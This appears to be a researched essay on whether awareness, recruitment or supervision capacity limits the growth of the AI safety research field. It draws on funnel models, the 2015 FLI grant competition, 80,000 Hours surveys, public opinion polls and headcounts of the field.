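# What limits the supply of AI safety researchers: awareness, recruitment or conversion to productive work

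## What it means for one stage to limit the supply of researchers

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical. Technical researchers test what AI systems can do, try to explain why the systems behave as they do, and look for ways to keep them within the limits their developers intend. Policy researchers study the laws and institutions that might help prevent the same harm. An AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is either kind of research. The field is small compared with the AI industry, and for about two decades its funders, teachers and employers have disagreed about what keeps it small.

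Some say that too few people know of the risk. Awareness here means knowing that some experts think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and roughly why. Most able programmers and mathematicians have never weighed that argument, and only people who have can go on to apply for jobs in the field. People who can open up a new line of research are rare in any population, so finding more of them may just be a matter of reaching more people. Awareness can also expand the later stages, because worried donors fund jobs and worried professors take on students.

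Others think that enough people have heard about the risk but too few of them act on it. Recruitment is the step from knowing of the risk to seeking work on it, by applying to a course, a fellowship or a job. A professor with her own laboratory may find the argument convincing and still never apply, because she would lose salary or rank, or because nobody asked her. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that it often saw people rule themselves out of jobs that suited them. On this view, recruitment can limit supply even when many recent graduates apply, if people like the professor do not.

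The remaining answer is conversion, the step from seeking AI safety work to doing useful research. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for newcomers, gave a strong version of this answer after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It argued that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and that money does not change this. Organisations short of senior people therefore hire only those who need little supervision, and many talented juniors find no way in. On this account, the field lacks absorption capacity, which is the number of new people employers can pay, supervise and use well in a given period. MATS Research chose the organisations itself and called the result a synthesis of impressions, so the interviews are better evidence of what employers believe than of how many people they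 would hire if they had more supervisors.

### One person's route

Lena, an invented software engineer, hears a long podcast interview about AI risk. She reads two of the papers mentioned in it and can now explain why some experts worry, so she counts as aware. A year later, a friend sends her a link to an evening course and she applies, which begins the recruitment stage. The course teaches her the vocabulary and the main arguments. She then applies for a fellowship, a programme lasting some months in which newcomers do research supervised by a mentor, who is an established researcher. She gets in on her second attempt.

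A research fellow's mentor gives her a well-defined question, and she runs the experiments competently. She does not yet have research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. After the fellowship, an organisation hires her. Her conversion is complete only when she produces results that other researchers can use, which takes another year of supervision.

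She could have dropped out at any of these points. Attrition is the name for such losses, whether between one stage and the next or from the field later on. If she does get through, the course, the fellowship and the employer may each count her as a success, and three tallies will have gone up for one new researcher. (Had she given the work only half her week, she would add half a full-time equivalent, the unit that lets part-time and full-time work go into one total.)

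We also can't tell from her career what any of the programmes caused. She might have got the same job without the fellowship. The fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter directly. The usual substitute is a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Their later careers give some idea of what Lena might have done without the fellowship.

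### Leaks and fixed capacities

People who run these programmes often describe the whole route as a leaky funnel, and it is tempting to call the largest leak the bottleneck. The arithmetic does not support this. If each stage passes on a constant share of the people who reach it, then

researchers = aware people × share who apply × share of applicants who succeed.

If 100,000 people are aware of the field, 2% of them apply and 3% of the applicants succeed, the result is 60 researchers. Doubling the number of aware people gives 120, and so does doubling either share, even though 98,000 people drop out at the first step and only 1,940 at the second. The formula therefore doesn't identify a bottleneck, and the choice of which stage to improve depends only on what each doubling costs. If a better course can double the share of applicants who succeed for a tenth of what it would cost to double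 awareness, the money should go to the course.

This conclusion holds with two qualifications, which make some doublings harder or impossible but leave the other improvements worthwhile. A share cannot exceed 100%, so improving a stage that already passes 75% of people can raise the total by at most a third. Also, the second 100,000 people to hear of the risk may care less about it than the first 100,000, so doubling awareness may yield less than double the applicants.

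A stage limits the supply of researchers when it has a fixed capacity. A fellowship with 40 mentors does not take twice as many fellows when applications double. Suppose 100,000 people are aware of the field and 2% apply, which makes 2,000 applicants. Training programmes have 120 places, 75% of trainees come out employable, and employers have 60 posts. The programmes then produce 90 employable trainees, but only 60 can become researchers because there are only 60 posts.

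| Change | Applicants | Training places | Employable trainees | Posts | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Awareness doubled | 4,000 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Training places doubled | 2,000 | 240 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Posts doubled | 2,000 | 120 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Posts and places doubled | 2,000 | 240 | 180 | 120 | 120 |

Posts are the binding constraint here, meaning that adding posts would increase the number of productive researchers even if the other limits stayed the same. Doubling the number of posts would add 30 researchers rather than 60, because employers would run out of employable trainees. Training places would then become the binding constraint, and adding more posts would not increase the number of researchers.

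In both the constant-share funnel and the fixed-capacity model, 100,000 aware people and 2,000 applicants yield 60 researchers, so we can't distinguish the models by counting the people at each stage in a single year. We need to observe how the other stages respond when one stage changes.

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, an 80,000 Hours post, discusses why the number of posts can stay fixed even when there is money for more. It reports on 2017 and 2018 surveys of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. The organisations all had fewer than 30 people. New staff need training, take time to earn trust, and use up senior colleagues' hours in the meantime, and one bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. An organisation that caps its growth for these reasons has, in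 effect, a limited number of hiring slots each year. A larger budget does little to raise that number in the short run, though this year's recruits may be able to supervise others in a few years.

The same post contains the best reply to the table in favour of awareness. When there are few slots, filling each with a better person matters a great deal. A programme that picks 120 trainees from 4,000 applicants instead of 2,000 may end up with better trainees, and the field may then produce more research with the same 60 researchers. How much more depends on whether the selectors can recognise the better applicants, which is far from certain when they are looking for research taste.

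### Empty posts among hundreds of applicants

So far we have assumed that any employable trainee could fill any post. Suppose instead that a post requires a quality that one applicant in 500 has, such as the ability to run a research project without supervision. If 300 people apply, there is about a 55% chance that none of them has it and the employer hires nobody.

The same thing can happen across a whole field. Suppose that 40 of the 60 posts in the example require independence and that 9 of the 90 employable trainees have it. Employers fill 9 of those 40 posts and all 20 of the others. The field gains 29 researchers, with 31 posts vacant and 61 employable people out of work. Employers who report a shortage of people and applicants who report a shortage of jobs are both correct.

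80,000 Hours helped popularise the phrase "talent gap" and later regretted it, roughly because a gap is some evidence that most people cannot easily fill it. Gaps usually exist because the skill needed is specific and rare. The organisation put the typical acceptance rate for a job application at 1 to 10%, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3 to 30%.

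Whether more applicants would help depends on where the rare quality comes from. If it turns up by chance in one person in 500, then 600 applicants leave the post empty only about 30% of the time, and publicity works. If people acquire it only through years of supervised research, newly aware students won't have it for years. If people in neighbouring fields already have it, the remedy is to recruit them. This last possibility makes the interviews by MATS Research harder to interpret. To a junior who can't find a mentor, a shortage of supervisors is a failure of conversion, but it may equally be a failure to recruit senior researchers. If each independent researcher can supervise two juniors and there is money for all three, persuading one such person to change fields adds three researchers, two of whom were already waiting for a supervisor.

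### Signs of a binding constraint

Development economists have studied a similar problem. A poor country may lack roads, credit, skills and sound courts, and its government can fix only a few of these at a time. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2008) argues for finding the constraint that binds most instead of giving governments long lists of reforms. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to find that constraint, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies its tests to the supply of skills. In this approach, an input binds only when it is scarcer than the other inputs it must be combined with.

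The most direct sign that a stage limits the supply of researchers is that output rises when someone loosens the constraint at that stage. Santos and Hani point out that Ghana greatly expanded its schooling after 1970 while its income per head stagnated, so more schooling did not remove whatever was holding incomes back. For AI safety, the corresponding question is whether the number of working researchers rose after a burst of publicity, a new funder or a new fellowship. Several of these have tended to arrive together, so comparison groups are important for separating their effects.

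A second sign is a high price or a long queue. Growth Lab, the Harvard research group that uses these methods, describes a binding constraint as usually short in supply and therefore expensive. Wages are a poor guide in a field of small non-profits, though. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract one more person, so the eleventh employee effectively costs twice the old salary. An employer can therefore badly need a certain kind of researcher and still not offer a higher wage. Employers' stated valuations, on the other hand, overstate what the next hire is worth to them. In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, employers said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions for a senior one, but they had already found and trained these people, and a new hire might not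 work out.

Queues can also mislead about which stage limits supply. In the invented example, 2,000 people queue for 120 training places, but more places would add no researchers because trainees join another queue when they leave. A queue marks the limiting stage only if no later stage has a queue. The number of people a fellowship rejects therefore doesn't show, on its own, that expanding it would add researchers.

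When a constraint binds, people also find ways to work around it. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, and they use fellowships as long trials before hiring. Both habits save supervision, as one would expect if supervision were the limit. But an employer with plenty of good applicants might do the same, so this is weak evidence on its own. The economists add a related test called "camels and hippos", after the idea that animals that need little water do best where water is scarce. If mentors are the limit, programmes that use few mentor hours per newcomer should be able to grow while the others stall, provided that their participants go on to do useful research.

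Each of these tests may give different results for different kinds of researcher. Technical organisations told MATS Research that they lacked people who could supervise, whereas policy work lacked people with direct experience of government. Some of the larger, established organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey reported no shortage of money or skilled applicants, and 80,000 Hours suggested that management capacity might be limiting such employers.

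The stage that limits supply can also change within a couple of years. 80,000 Hours described positions that had recently been hard to fill but then drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. It also noted that employers tend to report what they lack over the next year or so, while someone deciding whether to spend years acquiring a skill needs to know what will be scarce in five to twenty years.

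## Early grants and hiring rounds, 2015 to 2019

Before 2014, little was available to read about the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, worked on the problem, and the discussion website LessWrong published long essays about it. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*.

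Musk may have mattered more to the supply of researchers than all the book's other readers combined. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nobody knows whether he would have given the money without the book. If the book persuaded him, awareness first enlarged the field by increasing its funding.

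### The 2015 grant competition

FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's donation to researchers who proposed work on AI safety. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that all investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015). That overlooks the donors who already supported MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the narrower claim that these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The competition therefore comes close to a test of what happens when funding becomes available where there was almost none.

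By the end of March, about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. In July, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years. So about 12% of the teams won grants, which totaled about 7% of the money requested. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest grant at $1.5 million, which left an average of about $150,000 for the others.

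Open Philanthropy's staff, who read the first-round proposals, had a mixed impression of them. They found the general quality high, and more good work than $6 million could fund, so they added $1,186,000. But they also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than they had expected from FLI's poll of its reviewers, and they judged that their addition would cover everything the panel had ranked among the strongest. By that standard, the 300 applications contained about $7 million of strong work, out of the $100 million requested.

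Some of the best-placed researchers may have stayed away because the grants were too small. FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that the money hardly justified the long proposals, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were the reason but never found out. It also noticed that the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. A professor who already has a well-funded laboratory gains little from $100,000, so the competition is better evidence about researchers who were short of money than about those the field would have had to draw away from other work.

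Even among the winners, the money could not have added many full-time researchers. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy remarked that many had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. At $60,000 a year each, seven million dollars over three years would have paid for fewer than 40 graduate students. Professors may also have contributed time that their universities paid for.

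Some of that work would have happened anyway. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and seemed unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would quite possibly have done similar work regardless, as would at least some of the recipients of the six policy and strategy grants. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about academics who described their existing research in the language of safety and then carried on as before. Funding such projects increases the number of AI safety grants without adding researchers to the field.

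Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had studied the projects in depth. The follow-up also covered only the winners, although more than 250 other teams had applied. If many of those teams took up safety research anyway, a lack of money had not held them back. If hardly any did, either they needed the money or they had never been very interested in the subject.

### The claim that people were scarcer than money

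Four months after the awards, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) took the same competition as a sign that researchers were scarce. It defined a cause as lacking a type of talent when one more paid worker of that type would achieve much more than a donation equal to the worker's salary, and applied this definition to several causes, including AI safety research. The post treated Open Philanthropy's addition to the FLI competition as the amount needed to fund the remaining good proposals. It also said that the Future of Humanity Institute and a similar centre in Cambridge had just raised large grants and might not find talented researchers for all their positions. Other wealthy funders, it said, wanted to support safety researchers but thought that too few existed.

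The post gave two reasons why higher salaries would not close the "talent gap". Few people were interested in the research, and those who were would need many years to acquire the skills. The first is a problem of awareness or recruitment and the second is a problem of conversion, so the term covered different problems from the start. The post also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety. More candidates would not have persuaded these funders, who were waiting for a convincing result.

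Later evidence from the FLI competition weakens the idea that good proposals had run out. About eight of the 37 funded projects had ranked just too low to be funded from Musk's $6 million alone. Open Philanthropy read their first-year reports and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Grantees tend to describe their own work favorably, but if most of these projects went reasonably well, some of those that just missed the final cutoff might have too.

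In 2016, 80,000 Hours began surveying effective altruism organisations about what they lacked. *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports that 10 of the 16 organisations in the first survey were looking for generalist researchers. A year later, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much more good they could do over the following three years if they had twice the funding or twice as many talented applicants. The median estimates from the 18 who answered were 28% more with the extra funding and 40% more with the extra applicants (*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). In the *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), 37 leaders rated the shortage of talent at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the shortage of funding at 1.5.

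Most of these answers concern the wider movement. The people surveyed in 2018 included one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the AI Impacts research group and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and also staff of charities that worked on animal welfare or global health. Asked which skills their own organisations would need over five years, 20 chose operations, 20 chose management and 11 chose machine learning or technical AI expertise.

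In one question in 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a person who could get a job in technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, with a 10th percentile of about $350,000 and a 90th percentile of $8.2 million. 80,000 Hours warned that respondents had probably understood the question in different ways, and they had little time to think about it. A person who can already get such a job has passed every stage up to hiring, so the figure doesn't measure the value of a student who has just heard of the risk, or of someone who has taken a course and is still looking for a mentor.

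The same leaders ranked the stages at which the movement was losing the most. They put turning moderately involved people into dedicated ones first, helping dedicated people achieve more second, and reaching new people well down the list. Dedicated people included safety researchers but also very large donors. 80,000 Hours agreed with the ranking, and had shifted its own material towards those later stages over the previous year. Nine people from animal and poverty organisations placed the bottleneck earlier, at getting people interested and helping them take a first step. This difference between causes is a reason not to apply the overall ranking to AI safety without further evidence. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from May 2018, had already urged people to break the question down by cause.

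When 80,000 Hours later clarified the term, it listed the kinds of people each field lacked. For AI, these were machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood the safety problem, people who could run small non-profits, strategy researchers who could bring order to a field without settled questions, and policy experts able to take influential government posts. It said the shortage arose because large funders had entered these fields from 2014 on and demand for certain positions had jumped faster than anyone could train people to fill them. This account fits the FLI competition better than the original post did, because it allows for both plenty of applicants in 2015 and a shortage of a few particular kinds of people.

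### Hiring rounds with many strong applicants

By 2018 many people had heard that talent was scarce, and they applied for jobs. Open Philanthropy announced openings for research analysts in February of that year and advertised them widely, including on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organisation's aims. After three rounds of paid work tests, he singled out 58 as the best performers. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month trial, 12 took part, and it hired four of them. It hired a fifth person on test results alone.

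Open Philanthropy was hiring generalists to evaluate grants and examine how it chose between causes, not AI safety researchers, and nearly everyone on the trial spent part of it assessing the farm animal welfare programme. Its reason for hiring so few is still relevant to AI safety. Muehlhauser judged the candidates strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" them weak. The hiring team usually could not tell who suited the work until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new even to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show people and little training material. Muehlhauser thought writing that material could take years.

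His figures on where the candidates came from bear on awareness and recruitment. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from approaches to strangers. For three of the five people hired, he thought there was at least a 25% chance that the person would not have applied without personal encouragement, so encouragement may have accounted for all three hires or none. Even so, for this job, inviting people who already knew the organisation worked better than searching more widely.

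*After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes a candidate's 20 applications in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. It appeared under a pseudonym in 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The jobs all involved work on the long-term future, movement building or supporting roles such as grant-making, so this too is evidence about the wider movement. The candidate had taken talk of scarce talent as an invitation to apply, and summed up the message behind the rejections as "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". They said that if they had known the odds, they would have chosen their applications more carefully and looked at other careers sooner.

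Leaders who complained of a shortage and candidates who complained of rejection were mostly talking about different jobs. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' post about the value of recent hires wrote that for senior roles, employers would take almost anyone able to run a research group or an organisation's operations, while junior roles attracted far more good candidates than managers could train. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in the 2018 survey what held people back, one answered that the movement needed senior people to mentor junior ones.

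The same commenter gave a reason to be careful about applying the hiring evidence to AI safety. Good generalist researchers may be as rare as good technical safety researchers, but far more people can easily rule themselves out of technical work, since they know whether they can do the mathematics or the programming. A technical post might therefore attract far fewer applicants but just as many suitable ones, so we can't infer from the many applicants for generalist jobs in 2018 how many technical researchers were looking for work. The shortage of managers is more likely to have affected AI safety too, because small research groups also depend on a few experienced people.

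### Was the shortage one of vetting?

Two days after Muehlhauser's account appeared, a forum user offered another explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained* (EA person, 2019). The user argued that the movement had billions of dollars and many competent people without jobs, but too few organisations to use the money to employ them. New organisations could have done so, but grant-makers lacked the time to vet them and applied very strict standards, so money went to the established groups that needed it least. The user's example was a grant decision by EA Funds, a set of donation funds, in which the grant-maker suggested that recipients might spend the money on child care and better electronics. The user proposed hiring more people to assess proposals and then funding more organisations.

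The author presented this as an impression and invited readers to prove it wrong, but some other evidence supports it. In the 2018 survey, one leader wrote that $600 given to a fund whose manager had more time than Nick Beckstead, who ran two of the EA Funds, would do as much good as $1,000 given to the existing community fund. The FLI competition is a better example because it concerned AI safety and its results show one assessor's influence. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was then advising Open Philanthropy. He advocated for 11 first-round proposals, of which 10 advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that those proposals would have failed in the first round without him. If so, more than a tenth of the winning projects depended on one well-informed person having time to read the applications.

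Better vetting would probably have put more people to work, but it addresses only half of the problem Muehlhauser described. Even if Open Philanthropy had been able to identify the best 30 of its 58 top performers on the first day, it would still have had no training materials for them and no managers free to supervise them. New organisations avoid this problem only if their founders can supervise. Established employers were already trying to hire the senior people who could do that, so the shortage of supervisors would soon have limited the number of new organisations too.

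### A stock of persuaded people

In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (2025), Alejandro Acelas divides the field's history into conceptual work before 2016, the building of skills and careers from about 2016 to 2021, and "talent conversion" from 2022 onwards. In his account, Bostrom, the LessWrong essayists and other early writers established why the problem mattered, and their most engaged readers then founded organisations and learned to run programmes. When AI became famous, this community was ready to bring newcomers into useful work. If Acelas is right, early persuasion contributed far more than the few researchers it produced at the time, because later programmes drew on the people it had won over.

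Some of the evidence from 2015 to 2019 is consistent with this. Eight FLI grants went to people in effective altruism, who would quite possibly have done similar work anyway. These grants show that a group of convinced people existed before the money came. Most of the leaders in the 2018 survey took their first practical steps in the movement between 2008 and 2014, so they had years to gain experience before they led anything.

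But the arguments that won those leaders over were often not about AI. Of the 29 who told 80,000 Hours how they first came across effective altruism, eight mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, best known for his arguments about poverty and animals, and six mentioned LessWrong. Bostrom and MIRI got one mention each. The survey covered people who ran effective altruist organisations, and safety researchers might have answered differently. Still, the answers suggest that much of the community behind the later programmes formed around giving to charity and turned to AI afterwards, so a campaign that only spread the argument about AI risk might not have produced that community.

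The periods also overlap more than the scheme allows. The FLI grants paid for practical research in what Acelas calls the conceptual years, and by 2018 employers already saw conversion as the main problem. He offered the scheme as a naive explanation and asked readers what it left out. It lacks a comparison with a similar field that became famous without two decades of preparation. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the growth after 2022 came from the early community and how much would have happened with fame and money alone.

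Open Philanthropy's hiring round helps show which part of the preparation took longest. More people had been persuaded than Open Philanthropy could train and supervise. If AI safety was in a similar position, the field in those years was short of people who had done enough research, or run enough projects, to supervise others.

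## Public concern about AI and the size of the field, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a few months the dangers of AI were front-page news. This probably did more to spread awareness than any earlier campaign. If a lack of awareness had been limiting the field's growth, the number of safety researchers should have grown faster afterwards. The effect would take a year or more to appear, because newcomers need training, and would continue after public interest levelled off, because a larger pool of aware people can supply more applicants every year. If the limit was a shortage of supervisors or jobs, most of the newly interested people would still be waiting for a place.

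### How far public concern rose

Pollsters usually ask people how worried they are, but worry is only a rough guide to awareness. A person can know the experts' argument and reject it, or fear extinction because of a film. Few pollsters have asked the same question for long, and Our World in Data says that comparable opinion data on AI are rare.

Pew Research Center (2026) reports one of the longer American series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, and in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 38% were. The share reached 52% by the beginning of August 2023 and has barely moved since, with 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered. The whole rise took place in under eight months. About two-thirds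 of it came from people who had felt both equally, and the rest from people who had been more excited.

This question covers all worries about AI, including those that have little to do with catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Fear of losing a job does not in itself make someone more likely to apply for a safety fellowship.

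Polls about extinction come closer to measuring awareness in the sense used here. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov (2023) poll that November, the share was 43% of 1,989 adults. The trade publication MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the fall from 46% to 36% was probably real, but the rise from 37% to 43% could be partly chance.

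All of these readings come from after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how much concern it added. YouGov (2023) has an earlier baseline for Britain, having tracked what Britons saw as the top threats to human survival for six years before the share naming AI suddenly rose by ten points in 2023. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, endorsed by senior figures in the field, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT and the warnings came so close together that a yearly poll can't separate their effects.

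How many people say they are worried about AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. YouGov's question doesn't specify whether "concerned" refers to how likely extinction is or how bad it would be, and nearly everyone thinks it would be bad. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters that summer and found that only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely.

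Jain's poll also shows how little such beliefs change people's priorities. Only 6% of the voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. We shouldn't expect many of that quarter to change careers over AI. But a field of a few thousand people could double by attracting a tiny fraction of these voters, and the average voter is a poor guide to what an unusually worried programmer will do.

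Concern has also risen unevenly. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That could matter for policy research, which needs some people conservative officials will listen to. Many newcomers to the field are under 30. Among adults in that age group, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). If they want to make AI safer, the field should see more applicants in the next few years, but disliking AI could equally put them off studying it.

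### Counting people at known organisations

The most detailed public headcount of the field dates from 2022, and its compiler repeated it in September 2025. The 2022 count was about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in other safety work, such as policy research and advocacy. The 2025 count was about 600 and 500, respectively. By these figures, the technical workforce doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

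For the 2025 count, the compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries and 620 FTEs at organisations still active in 2025. Apart Research, which organises short research projects, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A corrected version of the list has 604 FTEs.

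People who knew some of the organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical FTEs there, while the list had 10. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. But an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs did relevant work. The count is best read as an estimate of the staff of known safety organisations rather than of the whole field.

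The count of non-technical FTEs rose from 100 in 2022 to 489 in 2025, but part of this increase must come from a broader list. The compiler added organisations between the two editions, so the counts omitted different shares of people and can't be compared directly. About 294 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the first count found only 100 in total. Some of those organisations have certainly grown, but the first count probably also missed people who already worked at them.

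A statistical model from 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the compiler counted 620, or 28% more. This surplus is weak evidence that ChatGPT enlarged the field, because estimates for earlier years have since changed by much more than 28%. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 more than doubled, from fewer than 50 in the 2022 edition to more than 100 in the 2025 edition. One reader inferred from these revisions that the 2025 figure was probably too low as well, and that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

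### Why the headcount cannot date a jump

Another fault, more important for this question, is that the count gives each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. The AI company Anthropic, founded in 2021, has 40 technical safety FTEs in 2025, so the series also shows 40 in 2021. Google DeepMind has 30 in every year from 2010. For organisations founded before ChatGPT's release, the series therefore includes staff hired after the release in the years before it.

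Adding up the 2025 list by founding date gives about 130 technical FTEs at organisations active in 2019, about 400 at those active in 2022 and about 620 at those active in 2025. On this method, the field grew by about 45% a year from 2019 to 2022 and about 15% a year from 2022 to 2025. But the method would produce a slowdown of this kind even if established organisations had done most of their hiring since 2023, so the figures are weak evidence against an awareness effect.

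The compiler fitted an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025, which gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% in technical organisations. An exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so it can't show whether growth jumped after 2022. The same two counts support growth rates of 15%, 21% or 26% a year since 2022, depending on the method. The 2022 edition estimated earlier growth at 28%.

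Other estimates do not settle the matter. Guesses at the number of technical researchers in 2022 ranged from about 100 to 300, a wider gap than the growth we are trying to detect. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the number working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 400 (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000), with three quarters of them in technical research. The field could have stayed the same size or doubled and still fallen within that interval.

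The only figures for 2026 are too rough to compare with 2025. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives the number of people working on AI alignment and control as "probably around 1,000". Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, has said he is fairly confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates from a forecaster.

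About 240 of the technical FTEs in 2025 were at organisations founded after ChatGPT came out. The largest of these is the British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, with 50 FTEs. The total is fairly reliable because it is based on founding dates and doesn't depend on guesses about past staffing. These posts are new, although some of the people in them must have moved from older safety organisations.

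### Safety papers at AI conferences

Conference papers have reliable dates, and counting them captures academics whom a list of organisations leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It mainly argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, but it also counts safety papers by year. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

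| Year | More concerned than excited about AI (US) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | Safety papers accepted | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 52% | – | – | – |

The number of safety papers grew by nearly 70% a year between 2020 and 2023, then multiplied eightfold in two years. Growth in the conferences explains only a little of this increase, since the safety share of accepted papers more than quadrupled. The increase after 2023 also fits an effect of ChatGPT, because researchers had begun much of the work published in 2023 before its release.

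It is less clear that concern about catastrophe caused the field's growth. *Whose Safety?* counts a paper as safety research if its main focus is aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Over the six years, 72% of these papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Companies want all three for ordinary commercial reasons. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about the control of untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Many safety organisations also do interpretability work, so some papers in the larger categories may still reflect concern about catastrophe. But chatbots gave researchers something new and important to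 study whether or not they feared extinction.

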